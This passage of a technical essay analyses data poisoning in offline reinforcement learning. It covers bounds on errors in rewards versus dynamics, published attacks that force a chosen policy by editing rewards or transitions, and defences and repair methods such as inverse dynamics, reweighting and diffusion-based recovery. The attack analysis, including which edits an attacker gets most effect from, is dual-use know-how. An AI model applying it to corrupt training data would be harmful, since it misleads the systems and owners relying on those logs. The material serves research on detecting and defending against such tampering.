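The junction involves a single decision, but in longer tasks an error in the dynamics can do much more harm than an error in the rewards, and the simulation lemma shows how much. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) credits the lemma to Kearns and Singh (2002).

Suppose a learner uses a log to estimate the rewards, R̂, and the dynamics, P̂, and then predicts the value of a fixed policy. In every state, its reward estimate for the policy's action is off by at most ε_R. Its estimated dynamics are off by at most ε_P in L1 distance, which is the sum of |P̂ − P| over all next states. Let V be the policy's true value and V̂ the prediction. Subtracting the Bellman equation for V̂ from the one for V gives

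V(s) − V̂(s) = (R − R̂) + γ Σ (P − P̂) V(s') + γ Σ P̂ (V(s') − V̂(s')),

where the sums run over next states. Each term has a limit:

- The reward term is at most ε_R in size.
- If rewards lie between 0 and 1, V lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ). Because P and P̂ both sum to 1, subtracting a constant from V leaves the middle term unchanged. Subtracting the midpoint of the range leaves values no larger than 1/(2(1 − γ)) in size, so the term is at most γε_P/(2(1 − γ)).
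- The last term is γ times an average of later errors. If Δ is the largest error in any state, the term is at most γΔ.

Adding the limits gives an inequality with Δ on both sides, and solving it gives

Δ ≤ ε_R/(1 − γ) + γε_P/(2(1 − γ)²).

With γ = 0.99, a reward error of 0.01 changes the estimated value by at most 1, while an L1 transition error of 0.01 could change it by up to 49.5. The transition error can have a larger effect because, like a false Bellman target, it affects all the later rewards that depend on the next state.

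The real worst case is lower than the bound of 49.5. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) derives a tight bound that grows less than proportionally with the transition error. We can find the exact worst case for this example by running the true and estimated models side by side, matched as closely as possible. With an L1 error of 0.01, they move to different states with a probability of at most 0.005 at each step. They receive the same rewards until their states differ, and afterwards their rewards differ by at most 1 per step. The total difference is at most 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − 0.995γ), or about 33. A robot that stays forever at a dock that gives a reward of 1 per step reaches this limit if the model wrongly gives it a 1-in-200 chance per step of falling into a ditch for good.

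An error of 0.01 in a reward and an error of 0.01 in a probability do not represent the same amount of tampering, so counting edited records gives a fairer comparison. Suppose an attacker edits 1% of the records for every state and action. Changing their rewards from 1 to 0 lowers the average reward by 0.01 and reduces value by at most 1. Changing their next states moves 0.01 of probability to other states, an L1 error of 0.02, and can reduce value by about 50.

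These figures are this large only if a wrong turn is permanent. The midpoint step in the derivation depends on the gap between the most and least valuable states. If a robot can soon drive out of the ditch, so that this gap is 5 instead of 100, the ceiling for an L1 error of 0.01 falls from 49.5 to about 2.5. False next states should therefore do the most harm in tasks with irreversible failures, such as a fall that ends the run.

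The lemma shows why accurate dynamics are worth having, but it implies that a learner relying on false next states can go further wrong than one relying on equally many false rewards. The lemma also requires P̂ to be accurate in every state, which can't be guaranteed for states the log hardly covers. The *Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* gives a second version that measures the model's error on the data distribution and adds a term for how far the evaluated policy departs from the behaviour policy.

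### Forcing a policy through rewards or dynamics

An attacker may want the learner to adopt one particular policy, such as always turning right at the junction. Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, worked out when this is possible. Their attacker gives a planning program a false description of the environment, and the program picks whichever policy is best under that description. The attack succeeds if the target policy earns at least ε more per step, on average, than every other deterministic policy. (Here ε is a margin, not a corruption rate.)

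They proved that an attacker who can change the rewards can always make the target policy the best one by lowering the reward of every competing action far enough. Finding the smallest changes that achieve this is a convex optimization problem, which standard software solves quickly. But the proof places no limit on the size of the false rewards. In a real log where rewards run from 0 to 1, the attacker might need a value such as −40, which would be easy to spot.

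An attacker who changes only the dynamics doesn't always succeed. If every state and action gives nearly the same reward, no change to the transitions can make one policy clearly better than another. At the junction, an attacker who edits only the outcomes of Left can give Right an advantage of at most 0.30, because the worst Left can do is never reach the dock.

Rakhsha and colleagues give a condition under which a dynamics attack is sure to be possible. It has to hold for every state s and competing action a, except where the target policy π already leads by the required margin:

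R(s,π(s)) − R(s,a) + B(s) − V_min − δ·span(V) ≥ ε(1 + D).

V is the target policy's value function, measured relative to its average reward. B(s) is the average value of the next state when the robot follows the target policy from s. V_min is the lowest value of any state, and span(V) is the highest value minus V_min. The attacker may reduce each transition probability, but not below a fraction δ of its true size. D is the longest average travel time between any two states under the target policy.

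In the proof, the attack makes competing actions lead to the worst state in the environment. The condition requires the loss from ending up there to exceed any extra reward the competing action gives, by enough to cover the margin. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, so some dynamics attacks may succeed without meeting it.

They tried both attacks on a chain of four states in which the robot moves left or right, and a move goes as intended at least 90% of the time. The target policy was always to go right. Reward attacks worked at every margin from 0 to 1, though larger margins required larger changes to the rewards. Dynamics attacks became infeasible at margins above 0.85. They also took longer to compute, at 3.3 seconds compared with 0.011 seconds for reward attacks. With 100 states, dynamics attacks took 157 seconds and reward attacks took 0.83 seconds. But a dynamics attack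 is easier to compute if it leaves the target policy's own transitions alone, and this version took about a second even with 100 states.

These limits apply when the attacker knows the true rewards and dynamics, the learner treats all the data it receives as accurate, and the environment is ergodic. In an ergodic environment, every policy keeps returning to every state, which rules out a ditch with no way out. In the survival instinct experiments, pessimistic offline learners sometimes did well with entirely false rewards, so a reward attack that always succeeds against a planner may fail against them. However, Rakhsha and colleagues note that their results carry over to a learner that estimates the environment from a poisoned dataset. A dynamics attack then means editing next states until the estimate of P matches the attacker's target.

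A longer version of the work, *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020), extends the results to discounted rewards and to attacks that change rewards and dynamics together. It also compares how much change each kind of attack requires. Lowering a reward by one unit lowers the value of that action by one unit. Moving probability from a good state to the worst one lowers the action's value by γ times the difference between the states' values for each unit of probability moved. Each unit moved counts as two units of change, because one entry falls and another rises. If both kinds of change are weighted equally per unit, changing the dynamics is more effective whenever the two states differ in value by more than 2/γ. With a difference of 50 and γ = 0.99, it is about 25 times as effective.

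The feasibility results give only qualified support for trusting the dynamics. An attacker can succeed more dependably by changing rewards, which leaves the recorded next states intact. But in long tasks with very bad states, an attacker who can edit both has good reason to start with the next states. The attack that Rakhsha and colleagues construct for their upper bound on attack cost changes transitions until changing rewards would add less to that cost.

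### Tests with random and noisy actions

Two 2026 papers test offline learners on data with random or noisy actions, and both describe the results as evidence of robustness to corrupted data. What the results show about the dynamics depends on whether the robot executed those actions or someone only wrote them into the dataset.

*Q-learning with Adjoint Matching* (Li and Levine, 2026) uses "noisy" datasets of robot-arm tasks, which expert policies collected while acting with added random noise. The arm therefore made the noisy movements, so the data cover more states. The changed collection rule in *Drift Q-Learning* suggests that the simulator also carried out the random actions, but the paper doesn't state this explicitly.

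The results fit the view that a learner can cope with bad behaviour if the outcomes are genuine. The method in *Drift Q-Learning* stayed close to its performance on clean data, which was 93% success on the cube task and 95% on the maze task. Li and Levine report that their method was also robust to noisy actions. The hardest noisy task in their comparison involves three cubes. No method in their main results averaged more than about 8 out of 100 on the ordinary data for this group of tasks, so scores had little room to fall. On the noisy task, their method lost only a little, and all but one of the other methods failed completely.

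Another of their experiments is relevant to the claim that all trajectories share the same dynamics. They replaced long maze runs with short segments, each covering at most four cells, so the learner had to combine pieces of different runs to complete a long route. Performance hardly changed, as one would expect if the transitions in separate runs describe the same maze. However, the same experts produced both datasets, and all the records were accurate.

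None of this shows that learners can handle falsified actions or next states. A more precise test would use the same random actions twice, once carried out by the robot and once only written into the log. Any difference in performance would then come from the mismatch between logged actions and outcomes. Neither 2026 paper makes this comparison.

Even when the robot carries out the noisy action, the log has to record the correct action. If a controller orders a left turn, a random disturbance makes the robot turn right, and the log stores the order, then the logged outcomes reflect the combined effect of the controller and the disturbance. That may be what the owner wants if the finished policy will face the same disturbances, but it will mislead a policy whose orders the robot carries out exactly.

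### Hidden variables and missing records

The behaviour policy cancels out of the estimate of P only if the recorded state includes everything that influences both the choice of action and its outcome. Suppose the road to the left of the junction is icy on one day in five. Left reaches the dock 95% of the time on dry days and 20% on icy days, which averages 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.80. The log doesn't record ice. An operator who can see the road and goes left only on icy days will produce a log in which Left reaches the dock 20% of the time.

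Every record in that log is true, and each next state matches the start of the following step. The estimate is as wrong as it was after someone edited 60 arrivals. Writing u for the hidden condition, the share of (s, a) records that end in s' is now

Σ ρ(s,u) β(a|s,u) P(s'|s,a,u) / Σ ρ(s,u) β(a|s,u),

with both sums running over u. The behaviour policy no longer cancels, because it determines how much weight each condition gets. Statisticians call this confounding, and it needs no malice. A doctor may give a strong drug mainly to patients who look very ill, and a log without that impression will make the drug look harmful. An operator who chose at random, or who couldn't see the ice either, would not cause the problem.

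Selective deletion breaks the argument in a similar way. If someone deletes 72 of the 80 runs in which Left reached the dock, the log is left with 8 successes in 28 attempts, or about 0.29, which makes Left look slightly worse than Right at 0.30. Checking successive states would not reveal the deletion, because the surviving runs are complete and genuine. The formula for the share of outcomes holds only if records stay in the log whatever the outcome. A company that discards recordings of failed runs violates this condition, even if it doesn't mean to deceive anyone.

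Accurate dynamics also don't determine the robot's goal. If someone consistently swaps the rewards for the dock and the ditch, the arrival counts remain correct, and the robot will use them to reach the ditch. Some loss under reward-only corruption is therefore unavoidable, even for a learner that knows P exactly.

### Data from different environments

The claim that all trajectories share the same dynamics fails when a dataset combines several environments. Suppose a second building has a similar junction, where Left reaches the dock in only 20 of 100 attempts. Combining the two logs gives 100 arrivals in 200 attempts, or 0.50, which is wrong for both buildings. Adding more records from the second building would make the estimate more precise but move it further from the correct value for the first building.

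This matters in practice because people with small datasets have good reason to borrow records. Qiao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning Against Dynamics Shifts*, give the example of a real robot with little data and an imperfect simulator that can supply much more. Citing earlier work, they note that simply merging datasets with different dynamics leads to worse policies. Both datasets may be recorded accurately, but the simulator's next states are only partly correct for the robot.

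Their own method treats the two sources differently. It uses records from the target environment as they are. For a borrowed record, a group of models trained only on target data predicts where the same action would lead in the target environment. The Bellman target then uses a low-valued outcome from those predictions instead of the recorded next state. They prove that this kind of caution prevents overestimated values if the set of outcomes considered includes every outcome possible in the target environment. If the set is larger than necessary, the estimates become too low.

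The defence still relies on dynamics, but only those in the target dataset, and it needs enough target data to learn them. Qiao and colleagues illustrate this need with the Hopper robot. They trained an existing method on a full target dataset together with a million records from a Hopper with restricted joints. When they changed the robot's movement at test time, performance fell by 40.9% under medium changes and 72.4% under large ones. With only a tenth of the target data, the losses were larger at every level of change, which they attribute to a wider gap between the true dynamics and those visible in a small dataset. These figures measure sensitivity to changes after training, so they don't show how much harm merging the datasets did.

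Their method also requires each record to be labelled with the environment it came from. Without that label, the source environment becomes another hidden variable, like the ice on the road. A log from a single machine can have the same problem if it covers several years, because worn joints or new tyres change how the machine responds. An owner who wants to rely on the dynamics therefore needs to know when and where each record was made and whether anyone has edited it.

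## Methods that use transitions to correct for false rewards and actions

If the next states in a log are genuine, the log's owner can use them to correct for errors in the other fields. False actions are easier to correct for than false rewards because they often conflict with the recorded change in state, which false rewards do not. To correct for false rewards, the owner also needs either a good guess about the attacker's method or some rewards known to be right.

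### Working backwards from a reward attack

In *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2021) consider an attacker who changes the rewards as little as possible to make one chosen policy look best, as in the work of Rakhsha and colleagues. The defender sees only the false rewards, but knows the true dynamics and that the attacker keeps the changes small.

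They measure a policy π by its score, ρ(π), which is its expected discounted return multiplied by 1 − γ. This puts scores on the same scale as single rewards. If R is the true reward function and R̂ the false one, the attacker solves

minimize ‖R̂ − R‖₂ subject to ρ̂(π†) ≥ ρ̂(π) + ε for every other deterministic policy π,

where π† is the target policy, ρ̂ is a score under the false rewards and ε is the margin by which the target must win. Many true reward functions could have led to the same R̂. The defender considers all of them and picks the policy with the best worst case:

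maximize over π the minimum over R of ρ(π), subject to R̂ being the attacker's solution for R.

If an attacker avoids unnecessary changes, any policy that it had to make worse will score exactly ε below the target policy, because a larger gap would require further changes. This gap is a sign of the attack. The defender only needs to look for it in policies that differ from the target in a single state.

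The dynamics are needed to undo the changes. Let ψ_π(s,a) be the share of discounted time that policy π spends taking action a in state s. These shares follow from P(s'|s,a), and a policy's score is the sum of ψ_π(s,a)R(s,a) over all states and actions. Banihashem and colleagues prove that the true rewards must have the form

R = R̂ + Σ αᵢ(ψᵢ − ψ†), with every αᵢ ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over the rivals that trail by exactly ε. In other words, the attacker moved reward away from the places that the rivals visit and towards those that the target visits. The defender doesn't know the amounts αᵢ, which could be very large. A policy is therefore safe only if its own visits overlap with each such rival's visits at least as much as with the target's:

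Σ ψ_π(s,a)(ψᵢ(s,a) − ψ†(s,a)) ≥ 0.

Among the policies that meet this condition, the defence chooses the one with the highest score under the false rewards. It finds this policy by solving a linear program, which standard software can do efficiently. The policy's true score is at least as high as its score under the false rewards, because undoing the attack cannot lower the score.

At the delivery robot's junction, where turning left is worth 0.80 and turning right 0.30, an attacker might want the robot to turn right by a margin of 0.1. The smallest change that achieves this lowers Left to 0.50 and raises Right to 0.60. The defender sees a gap of exactly 0.1 and infers true values of 0.50 + α for Left and 0.60 − α for Right. A robot that goes left with probability p then earns

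0.60 − 0.1p + α(2p − 1).

If p is below ½, a large α makes the result very bad. Setting p = ½ gives the best guaranteed result, which is 0.55 for any α. The defended robot then in effect tosses a coin, and recovers half of the 0.50 it would have lost to the attack.

The dynamics do not affect a single decision like this one. In longer tasks they determine every ψ, so a defender with the wrong dynamics would impose the wrong conditions. Banihashem and colleagues give their defender the exact dynamics and do not test it with dynamics estimated from a log.

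Their first simulation uses a chain of four states, with γ = 0.99 and an attack margin of 0.1. Under the true rewards, the best policy scores 0.34, the attacker's target policy −0.42 and the defence policy 0.03, so the defence recovers about 59% of the loss. (The caption to these results lists −0.42 as the target policy's score under the false rewards and 0.11 as its true score. This appears to be a mistake, since the defence would then do worse than the target policy it is said to improve on.) In a navigation task with nine states and a grid world with 18, the defence also clearly beat the target policy, as long as the defender did not underestimate the attack margin.

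Despite the guarantee, the defence may not beat the attacker's target. If actions barely affect which states come next, and the two policies score similarly under the false rewards, the bound limits the defence's loss to about half of the target's, as at the junction. But the bound depends on a condition about the visit shares. When that condition fails, the defence can be arbitrarily worse than no defence under some true reward functions that fit the evidence.

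### When the defender misjudges the attacker

The defender usually doesn't know ε and must assume an upper limit for it. If the limit is too low, the defender misses the attack and adopts the target policy. If it is too high, the defender may distrust unaltered rewards. For example, at an untampered junction, the reward for Left is 0.50 higher. A defender who allows for margins that large would take this gap as a sign of tampering, toss a coin, and earn 0.55 instead of 0.80. An attacker who knows the limit can also choose a margin just above it, although a wider margin requires larger changes to the rewards.

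Noise is also a problem because the defence looks for exact ties. Banihashem and colleagues count a rival as tied if its gap is within 0.0001 of ε. When they added random noise to the rewards after the attack, the defence missed some ties. A tolerance of 0.1 helped with noisy rewards but can lower the score when there is no noise. Rewards estimated from a finite log always contain sampling error, so the exact version would be fragile in practice. An annotator who makes random mistakes is not minimizing anything, so there would be no meaningful ties to find.

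### Trusted rewards with untrusted records

A dataset's owner who knows which rewards are suspect can delete them and keep the rest of each record. Suppose experienced staff scored 10,000 records and a careless contractor scored another million. The owner can take rewards only from the staff's records and use all the records to learn where actions lead. Research on this approach deals with missing rewards, not false ones, but deleting the contractor's scores produces the same kind of dataset.

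In *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2022) tried a crude method that keeps the true rewards on one part of the data and gives every other transition a reward of zero, the lowest possible. If the transitions with true rewards are a random tenth of the data, this shrinks each action's average reward to a tenth of its true value and leaves the ranking unchanged. The method works poorly when some good actions appear mostly in the rest of the data, because the zeros make those actions look bad.

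Their performance bound includes both the bias from wrong rewards, which grows in proportion to 1/(1 − γ), and the sampling error, which grows with 1/(1 − γ)² and shrinks as transitions are added. Accepting wrong rewards in exchange for more transitions should therefore help more in long tasks than in short ones.

The table gives their scores on Hopper, with CQL as the learner. The reweighted version favours transitions with high pessimistic Q-values.

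| Source of 10,000 rewarded transitions | Source of about 1 million others | Rewarded data only | Zeros for the others | Zeros, reweighted | True rewards for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Random policy | 77.1 | 78.8 | 82.1 | 86.1 |
| Expert | Medium policy | 77.1 | 64.8 | 78.1 | 64.6 |
| Expert | Expert | 77.1 | 108.4 | 106.1 | 112.3 |
| Medium policy | Random policy | 28.7 | 9.9 | 33.2 | 38.9 |
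| Medium policy | Expert | 28.7 | 106.7 | 108.9 | 107.5 |
| Random policy | Medium policy | 9.6 | 47.1 | 63.5 | 69.8 |
| Random policy | Expert | 9.6 | 95.9 | 101.2 | 102.8 |

The largest gains come from adding expert data, but they are weak evidence of how well the learner combined trusted rewards with the dynamics. When 99% of the data come from an expert, a pessimistic learner that stays close to the data will do well with almost any rewards, as the survival instinct experiments showed. A maze task for a simulated four-legged robot gives better evidence, because staying among recorded states doesn't by itself lead to the goal. With 10,000 expert transitions alone, the learner scored 17.2. Adding the medium maze's whole dataset with zero rewards raised the score to 82.7, close to the 83.1 the learner reached with true rewards throughout.

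A more obvious method is to train a reward model on the trusted part of the data and use it to score the rest. In the same maze, that method scored 0.0. Yu and colleagues suggest that the reward model overestimates the reward for some unfamiliar actions, and that the learner then favors those actions.

Hu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *The Provable Benefits of Unsupervised Data Sharing for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, deal with this by making the reward model pessimistic. They train ten reward models on the trusted data, take a low estimate from the set, and lower it further where the models disagree. Their analysis assumes that rewards and transition probabilities are linear in a known set of features. Leaving out constants and logarithms, it bounds the loss by the sum of two terms:

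1/(1 − γ)² · 1/√(N₀C₀ + N₁C₁) and 1/(1 − γ) · 1/√(N₀C₀).

N₀ and N₁ are the numbers of transitions with and without rewards. C₀ and C₁ measure how well each group covers what the best policy would do, with higher values meaning better coverage. Adding 990,000 unrewarded transitions to 10,000 rewarded ones with the same coverage cuts the first term to a tenth and leaves the second unchanged, because the added transitions contain information about where actions lead but not about rewards. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data Sharing through Kernel Function Approximation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) applies the same relabelling idea to a more flexible class of functions.

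The pessimistic reward model did best when the trusted data were poor and the other data were good. With 50,000 transitions with reward labels from a random policy and 100,000 without them from an expert, it scored 92.3 on Hopper and 101.4 on Walker2d. An ordinary reward model scored 84.7 and 95.3, and setting the missing rewards to zero scored 4.3 and 0.4.

Zero rewards failed here but scored 95.9 in Yu and colleagues' similar test. Yu and colleagues used CQL with a hundred expert transitions for every random one, whereas Hu and colleagues used IQL with only two for every random one. Staying close to the data helps much less when a third of it is random. Strangely, the true rewards scored only 40.1 on Hopper and 15.8 on Walker2d, well below the scores with learned rewards. Accurate rewards therefore can't explain the whole benefit, and the deliberately low estimates may be helping in some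 other way.

None of these experiments includes an attacker. An owner who relies on such a method needs the trusted rewards to be correct and cover the outcomes that matter. The next states must be genuine in all the records, because pooling a million false ones would corrupt the solution to the part of the problem the extra data are meant to solve.

### Inferring missing actions

A log can supply replacement actions more directly than replacement rewards. If the room warmed by two degrees in ten minutes, the boiler was probably on. Zheng, Henaff and colleagues (2023), in *Semi-Supervised Offline Reinforcement Learning with Action-Free Trajectories*, use this idea to fill in actions that are missing from most of a dataset:

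1. They train an inverse dynamics model on the trajectories that have actions. The model sees the previous, current and next states and predicts a normal distribution over the action taken. Training maximizes the probability it gives to the recorded actions.
2. They run the model on the trajectories without actions and fill in the mean of each predicted distribution.
3. They combine the two sets and train an ordinary offline learner on the result.

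In the main tests, only a tenth of the trajectories kept their action labels. This tenth came from the trajectories with the lowest returns, to make the task harder. In the most extreme version on Walker2d's medium-expert data, the labelled trajectories had an average normalized score of about 20, compared with 83 for a random sample. The learners were CQL, TD3+BC and Decision Transformer.

On the medium-expert data for Hopper and Walker2d, filling in the missing actions consistently beat training on only the 10% of trajectories with action labels. As the quality of the labelled trajectories rose, the learners matched those trained with every true action. Filling in actions also helped on Walker2d when only 1% of the trajectories were labelled. Performance improved more slowly on the medium-replay data, where the labelled trajectories remained very poor until the sample included the best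 runs.

Zheng and colleagues tested the method on missing action labels, not on labels an attacker had falsified. They knew which actions were missing, and all the remaining actions and states were correct. To use the method on a tampered log, its owner would first have to find the false actions, or at least a set of unaltered trajectories.

Their analysis also shows that an inverse dynamics model depends on more than the dynamics. By Bayes' rule, the probability that action a led from s to s' is

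P(s'|s,a)β(a|s) / Σ P(s'|s,a')β(a'|s),

where β is the behaviour policy and the sum runs over all actions a'. If only one action could have produced s', the behaviour policy cancels and the answer is certain. Otherwise the model relies partly on the habits of whoever chose the actions. At the junction, a robot that turns left half the time and reaches the dock has probably turned left, with a probability of 0.8/(0.8 + 0.3), or 73%. If a hostile operator goes left only once in 20 trips, the probability falls to 12%, although the junction is the same. A model trained on the first operator's trips would mislabel most of the second operator's arrivals at the dock.

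This is why Zheng and colleagues include the previous state. Once the current state is known, the previous one gives no further information about the dynamics, but it can help identify which of several policies was choosing the actions. In their tests, including it improved the final policy, while including states further in the future did not help.

Inverse models are now used to label actions far beyond these benchmarks. *On the Sample Efficiency of Inverse Dynamics Models for Semi-Supervised Imitation Learning* (2026) traces the simple two-step version, in which a policy imitates the inferred actions, to a system that learned Minecraft from online videos, and lists later uses in driving, computer-use agents and generated robot videos. Errors in inferred actions could therefore affect many systems that nobody has attacked.

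### Weighting actions by what followed

Another approach keeps the recorded actions but gives less weight to those that don't fit their consequences. *Conservative Offline Robot Policy Learning via Posterior-Transition Reweighting* does this for a robot policy that learns by imitation and uses no rewards. Each training sample contains a camera image, the robot's state, a written instruction, a chunk of 16 consecutive actions and a later image. The method tests whether the sample's context and actions are enough to identify the correct later image among several candidates.

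The line-up consists of the true later image and many images taken from other samples, all converted to lists of visual features. A small network called the scorer receives the current context and the action chunk, and assigns each candidate a probability. If the pool has n candidates and the true one receives probability p, the score is

T = log(p / (1/n)) = log(np).

A score of zero means that the scorer did no better than chance. The sample's training weight is then

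w = exp(T/β), limited to between 0.25 and 4,

where β controls how strongly the scores affect the weights (it is not the behaviour policy here) and starts at 1.5. With 100 candidates, a probability of 1% gives a weight of 1. A probability of 5% gives about 2.9, and 10% reaches the upper limit. At 0.2% the weight is about 0.34. The weight multiplies the sample's share of the ordinary imitation loss. If a sample has no usable later image, its weight stays at 1.

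The scorer could match images by their background and ignore the actions. An extra training term discourages this by requiring the true image to score higher with the real actions than with actions taken from another sample. On clean data, removing the limits on the weights lowered the success rate by 2.3 points on LIBERO and 6.5 on RoboCasa, two collections of simulated robot tasks.

With an ideal scorer and a very large pool, the average score approaches the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the outcomes that follow these actions and the outcomes in the pool. This divergence measures how distinctive the outcomes are, regardless of whether they are desirable. If a robot knocks a cup off the table and the result is easy to distinguish from the outcomes in the pool, its actions could receive a high weight, and the policy would then imitate them more.

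The corruption tests altered the training data but not the evaluation tasks. One test added noise to the actions in 30% of trajectories, another cut 25% of trajectories to between 40% and 70% of their length, and a third gave 20% of trajectories the wrong instruction. A final test combined all three. The table shows how many percentage points each method's success rate fell from its own result on clean data.

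| Corruption | LIBERO, ordinary fine-tuning | LIBERO, reweighting | RoboCasa, ordinary fine-tuning | RoboCasa, reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortened trajectories | 6.7 | 3.8 | 10.0 | 5.2 |
| Wrong instructions | 3.5 | 1.6 | 5.6 | 3.0 |
| All three combined | 12.9 | 6.8 | 17.8 | 9.8 |

When only the actions were noisy, ordinary fine-tuning lost 5.1 points on LIBERO and reweighting lost 2.4. Under combined corruption, reweighting scored higher than ordinary fine-tuning by 5.6 points on LIBERO and 9.4 on RoboCasa. The two methods were within 1.4 points on clean data, so reweighting made the policy more robust.

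The action-noise result is the most relevant to the argument about dynamics. The noise was added after the trajectories were recorded, so the logged actions no longer matched the movements in the images. In the 2026 tests of *Drift Q-Learning* and of Li and Levine's method, they probably did match. With the mismatched actions, a method that compares actions with genuine outcomes lost about half as much performance as one that does not.

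The other results are harder to attribute to this comparison. Shortening a trajectory or changing its instruction leaves the remaining actions and images consistent with each other, although a wrong instruction could interfere with how the scorer processes the context. The full method also gives the policy a form of memory that ordinary fine-tuning lacks. Memory alone made little difference on clean data, but the corruption tests compare only the full method with ordinary fine-tuning, so they don't show how much of the gain came from the weights.

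Tests on three real robots suggest that the method also helps with the inconsistencies normally found in mixed data. Training a single policy on data from all three robots and both simulators lowered the average success rate on the real robots from 60.8% to 50.0% with ordinary fine-tuning, but only from 67.1% to 63.8% with reweighting. Each of the 12 tasks had just 20 trials, so the averages are more reliable than the results for single tasks.

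All of these corruptions were random, and a deliberate attacker might get around the method because the scorer learns from the same corrupted dataset that it scores. Random noise gives the scorer no false pattern to learn, but an attacker could create one by always pairing a certain false action with a certain outcome. The scorer could then give the false records more weight than the true ones.

The limits on the weights only partly contain the damage. Suppose 30% of samples are false. If the scorer gives them all the minimum weight and the rest the maximum, the false samples' share of the training weight falls to about 2.6%. If an attacker reverses the weights, that share rises to about 87%.

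### When the outcome does not reveal the action

An inverse model can't identify a missing action with certainty if several actions lead to the same outcome. If a boiler reaches its temperature limit at 80% power, running it at 100% won't warm the room any faster, so the temperatures can't show which setting the controller used. The difference matters if the higher setting burns more fuel.

Filling in the mean action can make the ambiguity worse. Suppose a robot can steer left (−1) or right (+1) around a post, and the recorded states are too coarse to show which way it went. If the model assigns the two actions equal probability, the mean is 0, which sends the robot straight into the post. Drawing one of the two actions at random would avoid this, but only if the model can represent two separate possibilities, which the single normal distribution that Zheng and colleagues use cannot do.

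Poisoned labels create a different problem, because an inverse model reproduces errors in the actions it is trained on. Suppose an attacker relabels 30% of the full-power steps in the heating log as "off". If full power is 1 and off is 0, a model that predicts the mean will infer a power of 0.7 from the temperature rise that full power produces. More data won't remove the error if the attacker alters the same share of the new records. A small set of recordings made under supervision would help more than a large log of unknown origin.

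Even with honest labels, an inverse model is weakest at repair where it has few examples to learn from. Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic World Modeling*, note that experience gathered by an agent can make a world model more accurate in the situations that matter most for decisions. An offline learner can't gather new experience. Zhou and colleagues' coverage attack targets rare manoeuvres, so an attacker could choose the places where repair is weakest.

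Scale may reduce this problem. *D2E* (2025) describes an inverse model, trained on recordings of people using many kinds of desktop software and games, that can infer actions in environments absent from its training data. But some of an inverse model's estimates can still be inaccurate. *Synthesizing Dexterous Robot Demonstrations from Human Videos via Virtual Try-On* (2026) keeps its inverse model's estimates for the joints of a robot's hand but corrects the wrist position with a separate, more accurate reconstruction of the human hand.

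Finally, these repairs fail if the states are wrong. *Reinforcement Learning with Inverse Rewards for World Model Post-training* (2025) gives an example from a Minecraft scene in which the player is chopping a tree. Retouching only the cracks in the trunk changed the inverse model's prediction from "attack" to "attack, back". This sensitivity is useful in that work because it exposes flaws in generated video. But in a tampered log, an attacker who edits only the states could use it to make the repair introduce false actions, so an owner who suspects the states would have to repair them first.

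## Methods that repair corrupted states from the rest of the trajectory

A false state in a log usually has true states before and after it, and the environment's dynamics limit what its real value could have been. This can be enough to repair the log, even though the false states may also distort any estimate of the dynamics made from it.

### What the neighbours of a false state reveal

Suppose the heating log lists room temperatures of 17.0, 17.4, 12.0, 18.2 and 18.6 °C at ten-minute intervals, with the boiler at constant power. The room can't have cooled by five degrees in ten minutes and then warmed by six in the next ten. If it normally warms by 0.4 °C per step, with a standard deviation of 0.2 °C, the readings before and after the false one each imply a true value of about 17.8 °C. Each estimate has a standard deviation of 0.2 °C, and their average has a standard deviation of 0.2/√2,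 or about 0.14 °C.

More generally, the probability that the true state was s is proportional to

P(s | previous state, previous action) · β(a|s) · P(next state | s, a),

where a is the action recorded at that step and β is the behaviour policy. The dynamics supply the first and last factors. The middle factor helps because the controller chose its action in response to the state. If it uses full power only below 18 °C, a logged action of full power rules out a warmer room.

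Random corruption seldom removes all the information that nearby states give about a corrupted one. When 30% of states are corrupted, 91% of the corrupted states still have at least one uncorrupted immediate neighbour, and the chance that all ten of the nearest states are corrupted is about six in a million. Earlier repair methods made little use of this information. For example, the Robust Decision Transformer of Xu and colleagues corrects actions and rewards but not states.

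### Training a diffusion model on partly false data

Ambient Diffusion-Guided Dataset Recovery (ADG; Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) repairs a dataset before an offline learner trains on it. It uses diffusion models, a type of neural network best known for generating images.

To train a diffusion model, a programmer takes a clean example x₀ and mixes it with random noise ε:

x_k = √ᾱ_k · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_k) · ε.

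As the noise level k rises, ᾱ_k falls towards 0, so x_k contains less of the original. In ADG, k runs from 1 to 100. The network learns to predict ε from x_k and k by minimizing the squared error. After training, it can reverse the process by removing a little of the predicted noise at a time until the result resembles the training data.

This procedure assumes that the training examples are clean. If the false reading of 12.0 °C is among them, the network learns to reproduce it. When Liu and colleagues used ordinary training on corrupted data, the network could identify some false records at first but soon overfitted to them.

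Daras, Dimakis and Daskalakis (2024), in *Consistent Diffusion Meets Tweedie*, had already shown how to train a diffusion model when every example contains the same amount of noise. Let σ_n be the standard deviation of that noise. The programmer adds more noise until the total is σ_t, and trains the network to predict the recorded value from the noisier one. The best such prediction is a known mixture:

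E[recorded value | x_t] = (1 − w) · E[clean value | x_t] + w · x_t, with w = σ_n²/σ_t².

The clean estimate is the only unknown, so solving for it requires no clean examples. For instance, if σ_n is 1 °C and σ_t is 2 °C, w is 0.25. If the noisier value is 20 °C and the network predicts a recorded value of 18 °C, the clean estimate is (18 − 0.25 × 20)/0.75, or about 17.3 °C.

In a tampered log, however, some records contain noise and others don't. ADG therefore adds noise to all of them, up to level 30, and treats the results as equally noisy. *Ambient Diffusion Policy* (Wei, Pfaff and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training robots with demonstrations of mixed quality, explains that this can work because enough added noise makes good and bad data almost indistinguishable.

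Liu and colleagues prove a version of this for Gaussian corruption. For each corrupted number, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the noised true value and the noised false value is

½(ln f + 1/f − 1), with f = 1 + ι²ᾱ_k/(1 − ᾱ_k),

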